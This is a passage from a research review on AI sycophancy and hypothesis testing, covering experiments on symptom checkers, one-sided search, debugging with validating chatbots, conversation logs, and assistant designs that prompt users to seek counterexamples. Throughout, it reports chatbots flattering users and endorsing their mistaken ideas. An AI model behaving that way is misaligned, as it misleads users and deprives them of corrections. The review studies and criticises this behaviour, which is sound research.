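Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closer to measuring when people stop looking. They had 592 people discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then asked about a future conversation on the same subject with a friend, partner or relative. People in the sycophantic group felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (d = 0.26). With an effect of that size, a random person from the sycophantic group would feel more finished than one from the neutral group about 57% of the time. The sycophantic group also expected to need more effort to make the other person understand them (d = 0.18).

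Someone who feels finished with an issue may never discuss it with a friend who would have disagreed. Such a friend can act as the kibitzer did in the card experiments, by trying to disprove a partner's hypotheses. But the researchers measured what people expected, not whether they later had the conversation. In the three-week experiment, the sycophantic chatbot did not reduce the time people spent with others, although it made them more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice relative to friends and family.

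People also tend to choose agreeable assistants when they can. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

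People seem to like some agreement without wanting as much as possible. When Conlon and Schwardmann made an already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic, users rated it as less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time.

### When a symptom checker agrees or disagrees

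In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 people eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants chose among three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, chose again and rated their confidence again. The recommendation supported their initial choice in four cases and named a different diagnosis in the other four.

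| | After agreement | After contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 4.46 → 5.42 | 4.42 → 4.34 |
| Changed diagnosis | 1.2% of cases | 45.7% of cases |
| Average time to final choice | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Agreement raised confidence by almost a full point, while contradiction hardly changed the average. After a contradiction, confidence fell by 0.36 points in the 176 cases where participants kept their diagnosis. In the 148 cases where they switched, they were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one.

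Röthlingshöfer and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to confirmation bias, which here means giving more weight to evidence that fits a belief. They argue that someone who weighed supporting and contradicting evidence equally would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after agreement.

But an unbiased person could show a similar asymmetry. Suppose someone gives their preferred diagnosis a 60% chance and the other two 20% each. They believe the AI names the right diagnosis 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time. If the AI agrees with them, their confidence should rise to 87.5%. If it names one of the others, that diagnosis becomes the most likely at 54%, so they should switch to it. Their confidence in their final choice then rises by 27.5 points after agreement but falls by only 6 after contradiction, because they can switch to the diagnosis that the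 new evidence favors.

The asymmetry remained when the researchers compared only cases in which people kept their first diagnosis. But this comparison is uneven, because nearly everyone keeps their diagnosis when the AI agrees, while those who keep it when the AI disagrees probably include many who trust the AI less than average. Their distrust may partly explain why they lost little confidence.

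Participants often abandoned a diagnosis just because the AI contradicted it, so an assistant that falsely endorses a user's hypothesis may deprive them of a correction they would have accepted. The experiment does not show whether agreement reduces checking, because participants could not look anything up or ask questions. They decided quickly after the AI agreed, which suggests that they reconsidered little, but they may have been quick because they had only one diagnosis to consider, whereas after a contradiction they had two to compare.

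### What people search for

People's beliefs affect their searches even before an assistant agrees with them. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies on this, using Google, ChatGPT and other tools. Someone who thinks caffeine is unhealthy is more likely to search for its dangers. The search engine then returns pages about those dangers, which give the person little reason to change their mind.

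One-sided searching resembles positive testing because the person looks where they expect to find support, but it can be less informative. A participant who tries 8-10-12 could be told no if the true rule differed from their guess, but a search for the dangers of caffeine will return pages about dangers whether or not caffeine is harmful on balance. Such a search is more like the party question in the interviewing studies, whose answer revealed little about the stranger.

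Leung and Urminsky had limited success prompting users to correct for their own narrow searches. Changing the tool worked better, and people updated their beliefs more when a custom search engine or chatbot gave broader results than they had asked for. They could keep asking one-sided questions because the tool's answers no longer followed those questions so closely. An assistant that gives unbiased examples in the 2-4-6 task helps in much the same way, without requiring the user to run more negative tests.

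These results concern how a belief affects a search, but they don't test how an assistant's agreement affects what the user searches for next. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two experiments that come closer to testing this. In one, people asked more one-sided questions when they searched through a chatbot than when they used a conventional search engine. In the other, a chatbot that reinforced people's opinions made their questions even more one-sided. This evidence is more direct than a rating of certainty because it concerns what users chose to ask. However, the experiments used models that are now old and opinion questions, where nobody can say that a particular answer would have refuted the user's view.

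### Trying out a wrong idea

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, studied a task in which users could test their ideas and see the results. They asked 24 undergraduates, all novices in machine learning, to repair two programs that learn from data, one to predict whether people had high incomes and the other to predict wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors. One error was that the income data had ten times as many examples of one group as of the other.

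For each program, the students first wrote down hypotheses about what was wrong. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to change the code with a chatbot's help. Each student used one chatbot that validated mistaken ideas and another that tended to correct them. For instance, a student might ask how to stop a program from learning too little from its data when the program had fitted the data too closely. The students could see from the program's scores whether a change had worked.

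With the corrective chatbot, students achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing all the errors. With the validating one they achieved 5%, which was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the chatbots was statistically significant despite the small sample (p = .003). Bo and colleagues also divided the students' work into episodes, each with a single goal. They classed 47.4% of episodes with the validating chatbot as unhelpful over-reliance, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

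Part of that last difference follows from the definition of over-reliance. An episode counted if the student asked a question based on a mistaken idea, the chatbot confirmed the idea, and the student acted on it. A chatbot that usually corrects mistakes gives students few opportunities to over-rely in this sense. A more direct measure would be how often students acted on a mistaken idea, rather than trying something else, when a chatbot had confirmed it.

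The experiment also cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of bad advice. The corrective chatbot told students more about the real errors, so they could have done better without changing how they tested ideas. Still, the results show that feedback doesn't guarantee recovery. Students with the validating chatbot could see their scores throughout, yet on average they did not get to the important errors in the time they had.

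In pilot sessions, the two chatbots behaved much alike when some students asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", so the researchers encouraged participants to start from their own hypotheses. Users who keep their guesses to themselves give an assistant less to agree with, so the harm in this experiment may not extend to them.

### Checking and challenging in real conversations

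In laboratory studies, researchers decide what people work on and often how long they spend on it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, instead examined 489,283 answers from AI assistants, each with the user's next message. The conversations were ones that people had shared publicly or agreed to release for research. A language model classified each user message as accepting, checking or challenging the answer. Users check an answer by asking questions such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?", and challenge it by disputing it or proposing a correction. Continuing without doing either counts as accepting, even if the user doesn't express agreement.

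The classifier excluded about a quarter of the pairs because the assistant had made no checkable claim or the user had not responded to one. In the remaining 368,644 pairs, users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time, but this rate varied widely between conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers.

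The next table shows what users did in the exchange immediately after accepting, checking or challenging an answer.

| User's previous message | Next: accepts | Next: checks | Next: challenges | Next: not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checked | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Challenged | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

The pattern in the table arises mainly because some conversations contain more questioning throughout, not because questioning one answer leads users to question the next. Biswas and Lin tested this by shuffling the order of the messages within each conversation, which removes any effect of one message on the next but keeps the differences between conversations. In the original order, users checked 13.6 percentage points more often after a check than after accepting an answer. After shuffling, the gap was still 10.8 points.

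Biswas and Lin did not record whether each answer agreed with something the user believed, so their analysis does not show what users do after an assistant agrees with them. The 71.3% of messages classed as accepting may follow agreement, disagreement or an answer to a neutral question. Users may also have good reason to accept an answer, since many answers are correct.

The categories also fit hypothesis testing poorly. Suppose an assistant endorses "add two each time" and the user then proposes 2-4-7. This negative test could refute the hypothesis, but the classifier might count it as accepting because the user neither asked for support nor objected. "Are you sure?" counts as checking, but the user is only asking the assistant to judge its own answer, and a sycophantic assistant may change that answer because the user sounds doubtful.

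The conversation records also don't show checks users make elsewhere. A user who consults a textbook and returns satisfied looks the same as one who accepted the answer immediately, and the data exclude final answers that received no reply. Researchers could still use the records to address the question if they labelled each answer by whether it agreed with a hypothesis the user had stated. They could then compare what the same user did after agreement and after disagreement, to account for people who question everything.

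### When agreement is harmless or useful

Agreement is the right response when the user is right, and unwarranted contradiction can do harm, as the self-diagnosis experiment helps illustrate. Suppose 70 of 100 people choose the right diagnosis at first, and an assistant contradicts all 100. If right and wrong users switch at the rate seen in that experiment, about 32 people will give up a correct answer. About 14 of the other 30 will switch, and even if all 14 choose correctly, only about 52 people will end up right. An assistant that agreed with everybody would have left about 70 right. Neither assistant's response depends on the evidence, but the agreeable one does less harm because most people started with the right answer.

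Indiscriminate contradiction can help more when the problem is harder. If only 20 of the 100 had been right at first, it would lose about 9 correct answers and could gain as many as 37. Most people's first hypothesis is also wrong in the 2-4-6 task. An assistant has to choose between these policies only when it is guessing the answer.

Kind wording might also help people accept unwelcome information. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes a project by Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. They doubt that sycophancy is always harmful, and they distinguish numerical sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer from the facts towards the user's belief, from verbal sycophancy, meaning flattery, reassurance and a pleasing tone. Raux compares the verbal kind to advice from a friend, which people may take better when it is supportive.

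In a project still under way, researchers vary both kinds of sycophancy in the AI's answers and ask users how confident they are at the start and how much sycophancy they notice. The results could show whether a warm correction works better than a blunt one, and for whom. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for a similar benefit in their own conversations and found no evidence that flattery or validation made critical information easier to accept.

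Their experiment supports another reason to think sycophancy may do limited harm: users may learn to allow for it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after a chat than less frequent users did (p = 0.02). But the experiment did not assign how often participants used AI, so frequent users may also have asked better questions or differed in some other way.

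Other experiments raise doubts about how well people notice flattery. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, 71% of the students described no difference in agreeableness between the two chatbots they had used. In the political experiments, people considered the affirming chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. The first result is not decisive, because a person may fail to tell two chatbots apart and still discount what both say. The second is harder to reconcile with discounting, because people who see a chatbot as unbiased have no obvious reason to give its support less weight.

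Learning to discount what an assistant says also depends on finding out when it was wrong. Someone who follows its advice on a tax calculation may later learn of a mistake from the tax office, but someone who asks whether their view of a quarrel is fair may never get a clear answer. A person whose positive tests keep succeeding doesn't get one either. Knowing that a chatbot might be sycophantic only partly protected even the ideal reasoners simulated by Chandra and colleagues.

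### Applying these results to hypothesis testing

The effect of agreement on confidence is the most likely to carry over. It appeared in the medical and political experiments, and Batista and Griffiths found that confidence rose after people saw examples that fitted their guesses about a number rule. Wason told his students to announce a rule when they felt highly confident, so anything that raises confidence could lead people to stop testing sooner. That is an inference, because none of these experiments counted how many tests people ran before committing to a hypothesis.

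The effects on attitudes and quarrels carry over less well to rule-discovery tasks. No true rule settles whether someone should support gun control, so becoming more certain about it isn't necessarily an error. Few people care as much about being right about number triples as they do about being in the right in a quarrel. They may eagerly accept flattery about their conduct and still be willing to try 2-4-7, a triple that could disprove their hypothesis.

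How users respond to an assistant's verdict may also depend on whether they can test the matter themselves. The participants in the medical experiment had only their own judgement and the AI's, so they relied heavily on its verdict. Someone who can propose triples and get accurate answers can find out that the assistant was wrong. The programming students could also check the assistant using their scores, and most still did badly with the validating chatbot, but those scores were much harder to interpret than a yes or a no.

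No experiment here recorded whether agreement changes the balance between positive and negative tests. The nearest equivalent to a positive test is a one-sided question to a chatbot. A like-minded chatbot makes such questions more common, which gives some reason to expect fewer negative tests. Whether fewer negative tests would lead to fewer falsifications depends on how the user's hypothesis relates to the true rule.

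## Assistant designs that prompt users to look for counterexamples

Suppose a user has seen 2-4-6 and tells an assistant that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". The assistant knows the true rule and can reply in four ways. It can give an example that agrees with the guess, such as 8-10-12. It can give an unbiased example, picked at random from all the triples that fit the true rule. It can give a counterexample, such as 2-8-14. Or it can ask the user to name a triple that would prove the guess wrong.

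The true rule determines what the user can learn from each reply. The table compares three possible rules for whole numbers from 1 to 100.

| Reply | "Any three even numbers" (guess too narrow) | "Any three numbers below 20" (guess overlaps) | "Even numbers going up by two, all below 20" (guess too broad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting example | 8-10-12 refutes nothing | 8-10-12 refutes nothing | 8-10-12 refutes nothing |
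| Unbiased example | Nearly always refutes the guess, e.g. 18-4-10 | Nearly always refutes the guess, e.g. 7-15-3 | Never refutes the guess |
| Counterexample | 2-8-14 qualifies | 2-8-14 qualifies | 30-32-34 does not qualify |
| Question | Helps if the user tries, say, 2-4-8 | Helps if the user tries 2-4-8 or 30-32-34 | Helps if the user tries 30-32-34 |

The fitting example is the same under all three rules, so it can't help the user tell them apart.

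When the guess is too broad, every triple that follows the true rule also fits the guess, so unbiased examples cannot refute it. Several of them could still make the user suspicious, but only if the user notices that the numbers are all small. Of the 48 triples that fit the guess, only seven stay below 20 and so follow the true rule. Three random examples from those seven are therefore about 320 times as probable under the true rule as under the guess.

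A counterexample to such a guess has to break the true rule. The disconfirming assistant in Batista and Griffiths's experiment could not have supplied one, because it had to show triples that fit that rule.

The question supplies no evidence until someone checks the triple that the user names, and the user may name an unhelpful one. If the rule is "any three even numbers", the answer to 1-3-5 is no, as the user expects, but that doesn't show whether the numbers must go up by two. The question's advantage is that an assistant can ask it without knowing the rule. Batista and Griffiths tested the other three kinds of reply but not this one.

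An assistant rarely knows the answer outside a puzzle, so most designs have the user help look for counterexamples. The next table shows how five designs might respond to the same guess.

| Design | Possible response to "even numbers going up by two" | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | "What answer would change your mind?" | Several trials; the Socratic PAUSE is only a proposal |
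| Critiques beside the output | A note that every triple so far has had equal steps | One small trial |
| Evidence for and against | Several candidate rules, with the triples that support or contradict each | Two controlled experiments |
| An assigned dissenter | An argument that the rule is "any three even numbers" | Trials with groups |
| Own view first | No help until the user has tried some triples alone | One controlled experiment |

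The trials used essays, legal categories, word puzzles and other tasks, but not number rules, so how well their results apply to rule discovery is a matter of judgement.

### Questions before answers

A question can lead users to find an error themselves. *Thinking Is Not Writing*, a 2026 paper on a Socratic writing chatbot, cites an experiment by Danry and colleagues in which people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when the AI gave feedback as questions than when it gave direct explanations.

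Cao, Shigyo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue*, built a chatbot that answers a learner and then suggests four follow-up questions based on Aristotle's four kinds of cause. In a study with 36 people, it produced more engaging conversations and more varied perspectives than a comparison version. But a learner can explore what something is made of, or what it is for, without considering what observation would show that a belief about it is wrong.

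Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested a prompt aimed more directly at hypothesis testing. They had 214 people review five AI-written drafts, each with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five contained planted errors. One group identified the assumptions behind steps in the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

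People who answered the "what if" questions accepted flawed drafts more often than those who looked for assumptions (corrected p = .008). Neither group differed reliably from the group with no questions. In separate interviews, people tended to treat the "what if" questions as a request to double-check the plan's logic, and one said that answering them "interrupted my thought process". A user can also imagine a different plan without checking the draft. In the number task, for example, a user could wonder what would happen if the steps were unequal, but would learn more by trying 2-4-8.

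A second analysis in the paper seems to contradict the first. The assumptions group had the highest accuracy in the raw figures, but it has the lowest in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The model also reverses the order of the other groups and shows drafts with errors as easier to judge, although they were harder in the raw figures. The paper doesn't address the discrepancy. Correct and incorrect answers may have been swapped in the model, in which case its results would support the assumptions prompt.

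Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, propose a fuller routine for researchers who use AI, which they have not yet tested. The name stands for its five steps:

1. **P**in down the claim, by restating it in one's own words.
2. **A**sk and challenge, by looking for an objection that could change the decision.
3. **U**ncover assumptions and alternatives, including other explanations of the same facts.
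4. **S**crutinise the evidence, using a source, test or observation outside the conversation.
5. **E**xercise judgement, and record whether to accept, revise, reject or defer the claim.

Researchers would pause when an idea takes on a new role, such as when they choose a hypothesis from a brainstorm or turn a result into a claim.

In an invented example, an AI-designed robot controller makes smaller errors in simulation than an existing one. Before treating this as evidence that the controller is ready for use, the team asks what an expert would object to. They realise that nobody has compared the simulated sensor noise with real measurements or tuned the old controller as carefully as the new one. The new controller could therefore have looked better even if it wasn't. A user in the number task can similarly ask whether 8-10-12 would have got a yes under some other rule.

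Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest comparing the routine with unrestricted AI use, a generic checklist and a delay of the same length. Participants would work on tasks with known flaws, and researchers would record whether participants carried forward a planted false premise. The delay group is important because pausing alone might help. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that people could complete the steps without checking anything, and that objections from the same conversation may share its mistaken premise.

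### Critiques beside the output

*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposes that AI act as a "provocateur" that criticises a user's work. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tested a version of this idea with 24 people, who each shortlisted either charities to fund or films for a family evening. An AI system suggested criteria for choosing, such as a film's box-office takings. Half the participants also saw a short criticism of each criterion, for instance that takings measure a film's popularity more than its quality.

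Some people who thought aloud reconsidered a criterion after reading the criticism. But the two groups took almost the same number of actions, 155 with criticisms and 152 without. Shortlists varied more among people who saw criticisms, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

People who saw criticisms agreed less that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong, averaging 3.08 out of 5 compared with 4.08 (p = .039). They may have relied on the criticisms instead of questioning the AI themselves. However, Drosos and colleagues tested about 30 questionnaire items on reflection separately, so one or two such results could arise by chance. The shortlists also had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether criticism helps people discover that they are wrong.

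### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against several options without recommending one. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, a 2025 clinical case study, contrasts this with systems that "recommend and defend" a single answer. For a skin lesion, an evaluative system would filter out unlikely conditions and show the evidence for and against melanoma and each other plausible diagnosis. In the number task, it could list "any three even numbers" beside the user's guess, which would help a user who had not thought of that rule.

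Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested the idea with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. For each post, participants chose which legal provision it violated. A third worked without AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

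When the AI was wrong, 74% of people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision, compared with 46% of those who saw one suggestion. When it was right, the figures were 82% and 86.7%, respectively. That difference was not significant, but the researchers could not rule out a loss of more than five points. If these figures are accurate, showing both sides produces more correct choices overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time.

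People did better with the two-sided version even though it gave the stronger arguments for the wrong provision. They may have benefited from the arguments against that provision or from not seeing one answer highlighted, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The two-sided version did not improve the written reasons people gave for their reports.

In another experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy was similar whether people received a recommendation, evidence alone or no help, but recommendations made them accept a theme on less evidence.

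Benk and Miller measured this with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell true themes from false ones and how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of true themes a person accepts, F the share of false themes they accept, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

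Suppose one person accepts 50% of true themes and 16% of false ones, while another accepts 69% and 31%. Both have a sensitivity of about 1, and if half the themes are true, they are right 67% and 69% of the time. But the second person has a lower threshold, zero rather than about 0.5, and so accepts nearly twice as many false themes.

Compared with no AI, a recommendation alone lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not a reliable change. The gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is small, so the case for leaving out a recommendation is weaker when it comes without an explanation. If the same happens in rule discovery, an assistant that endorses a guess could lead people to announce it after fewer tests.

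Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose representing the evidence as formal arguments that support or attack each hypothesis. Different AI models could then contribute competing arguments. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trial.

### An assigned dissenter

Groups sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, a 2026 paper on AI that disagrees with designers, people in this role can struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and their objections may be superficial. The paper also describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate in groups predicting risks. The model improved decisions under some conditions and led groups to examine the information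 more carefully.

A dissenting assistant can also support someone who already disagrees. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, a 2025 study of group decisions, a junior member said of the AI's objections, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But junior members said its effect on decisions was subtle, and one thought it was not worth the effort if the outcome would be the same.

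These assistants mainly supplied arguments, while the kibitzer in the card experiments also played cards that tested the hypothesis. An assistant that argues for "any three even numbers" gives the user another rule to consider, but the user still needs to test a triple such as 2-8-14 to find out which rule is right.

### Forming a view before using AI

If users work alone first, they can't adopt the assistant's ideas before forming their own. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested this with 393 people who played members of a city council. They read seven documents and wrote an essay on whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all.

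| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 |

Essays scored higher for valid arguments and the use of sources. With 10 minutes, early access led to significantly better essays than late access. With 30 minutes, people who started alone scored higher, but no difference between any two groups was significant. The evidence that the best time for access depends on how long people have is stronger than the evidence that starting alone is better.

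One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for the settlement and the number against it. Among people given 30 minutes, those who used the chatbot late were significantly less one-sided than those without it, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight of the 48 people in the late-access group had written only arguments against the settlement before the chatbot became available. They then added an average of 2.22 arguments for it, which the chatbot had also mentioned. People who never used the chatbot were the most one-sided, so working alone did not produce balance.

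The chatbot had no instructions to flatter, and in Zhi and colleagues' example, the user did not reveal a preference when asking whether the city should accept or reject the offer. A user who forms a view first and then states it gives a sycophantic assistant something to agree with. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, a 2025 paper on decision support, describes a design in which users explain their reasoning and the AI extends it. This design could carry the same risk, because extending reasoning that starts from a wrong guess could strengthen the error.

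### What these designs cost

Prompting users to think again slows them down. When the AI's help was correct in the legal task, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments on both sides and 204 seconds with one suggestion. In the word puzzles, people took an average of 48.5 seconds with evidence alone and 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. An extra 20 seconds may be worthwhile for a medical decision but not for choosing a film.

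People may also find the prompts annoying. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues found that making people consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, but users often found the most effective versions frustrating. One participant in the experiment by Drosos and colleagues was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it", and others said they would pay less attention to criticisms when in a hurry. Many people prefer agreeable chatbots when given a choice, so those who most need to be challenged may be the most likely to turn the prompts off.

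Frustrated participants may leave an experiment, which makes its results harder to interpret. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but 60 finished in the group without prompts and only 45 in the assumptions group, so at least a quarter of the assumptions group must have left. If the least patient people left, the prompt could look better than it was. The prompt probably doesn't fully explain the losses, since 59 people finished in the group that received both kinds of prompt.

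Another drawback is that users may lose confidence in a correct hypothesis. The size of this loss can be roughly estimated from averages published by Batista and Griffiths. In the disconfirming group, confidence fell less among people who did not find the rule than it did overall, so the 14% who did find it must have lost about 50 points on average. The same calculation gives a loss of about one point for people who found the rule with the confirming assistant.

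The estimate for the disconfirming group is based on about 14 people. Some loss of confidence is also reasonable after a first guess fails. But people who find the right rule and have little confidence in it may abandon it at the next objection. An assistant could make this less likely by pointing out when a hypothesis has passed a test it might have failed.

### Why always disconfirming is a mistake

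An assistant policy of always telling users to try something that breaks their own rule would often fail. The table shows why, giving the chance that a random test will refute "even numbers going up by two" under each of the three true rules from the opening example.

| True rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Any three even numbers | 0% | 12.5% |
| Any three numbers below 20 | 85% | 0.7% |
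| Even numbers going up by two, all below 20 | 85% | 0% |

The policy works best for the first rule. Under the third rule, it would steer the user away from testing 30-32-34 and towards tests that can only produce the expected answer, "no".

An assistant that doesn't know the rule could ask the user for one positive test and one negative test. For the positive test, it should suggest something unlike the cases the user has already tried, such as much larger numbers. It could also ask which answer to each test would count against the guess, so that the user doesn't treat every "no" as a refutation.

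An assistant could also supply unbiased examples while the user keeps running positive tests. The examples and the tests can reveal opposite kinds of error, so together they cover all three situations. The assistant needs a supply of qualifying cases but doesn't need to know the rule. For example, an assistant helping a doctor could pick random patients with a disease from the records instead of looking for patients who match the doctor's theory.

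### What to measure

A trial of any of these designs should report the discovery rate, preferably split by whether each person's first guess was right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly measured both how often people accepted correct AI answers and how often they rejected a wrong answer and found the right one. On logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw AI-written explanations accepted 89.2% of correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of wrong ones. For rule discovery, the equivalent figures would be the share of correct first guesses that people keep and the share of wrong ones that they replace with the true rule.

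Researchers should also report how many tests refuted a hypothesis and how many fell outside each person's current hypothesis, for instance with the ratio used by Wason and *Failing to Falsify*.

In less artificial tasks, researchers can record when people consult other evidence. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, a 2026 classroom experiment on climate change, used an assistant that asked Socratic questions and raised arguments students had missed. The researchers logged how often students checked the AI's claims against the sources provided, but only for the group with the assistant. To show that a design increases checking, a trial would also need to log checking in a group with an ordinary assistant.

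The third measure is calibration, or how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. When Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles, explanations raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while accuracy stayed at about 49%. Lower confidence isn't necessarily an improvement. If 30 of 100 people find the rule and everyone reports 30% confidence, average confidence matches accuracy exactly, but the ratings don't distinguish the people who found the rule from those who didn't.

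The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between each person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if they are right, 0 if they are wrong), so lower is better. If 30 of 100 people are right and everyone says 30%, the score is 0.21. If those 30 say 90% and the other 70 say 10%, it falls to 0.01. Researchers should also report average confidence separately for people who are right and people who are wrong, because otherwise a design that makes everyone doubtful could pass for one that helps people recognise their errors.

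All these measures should account for people who leave early, because a design that drives away the most confused users could otherwise look successful.
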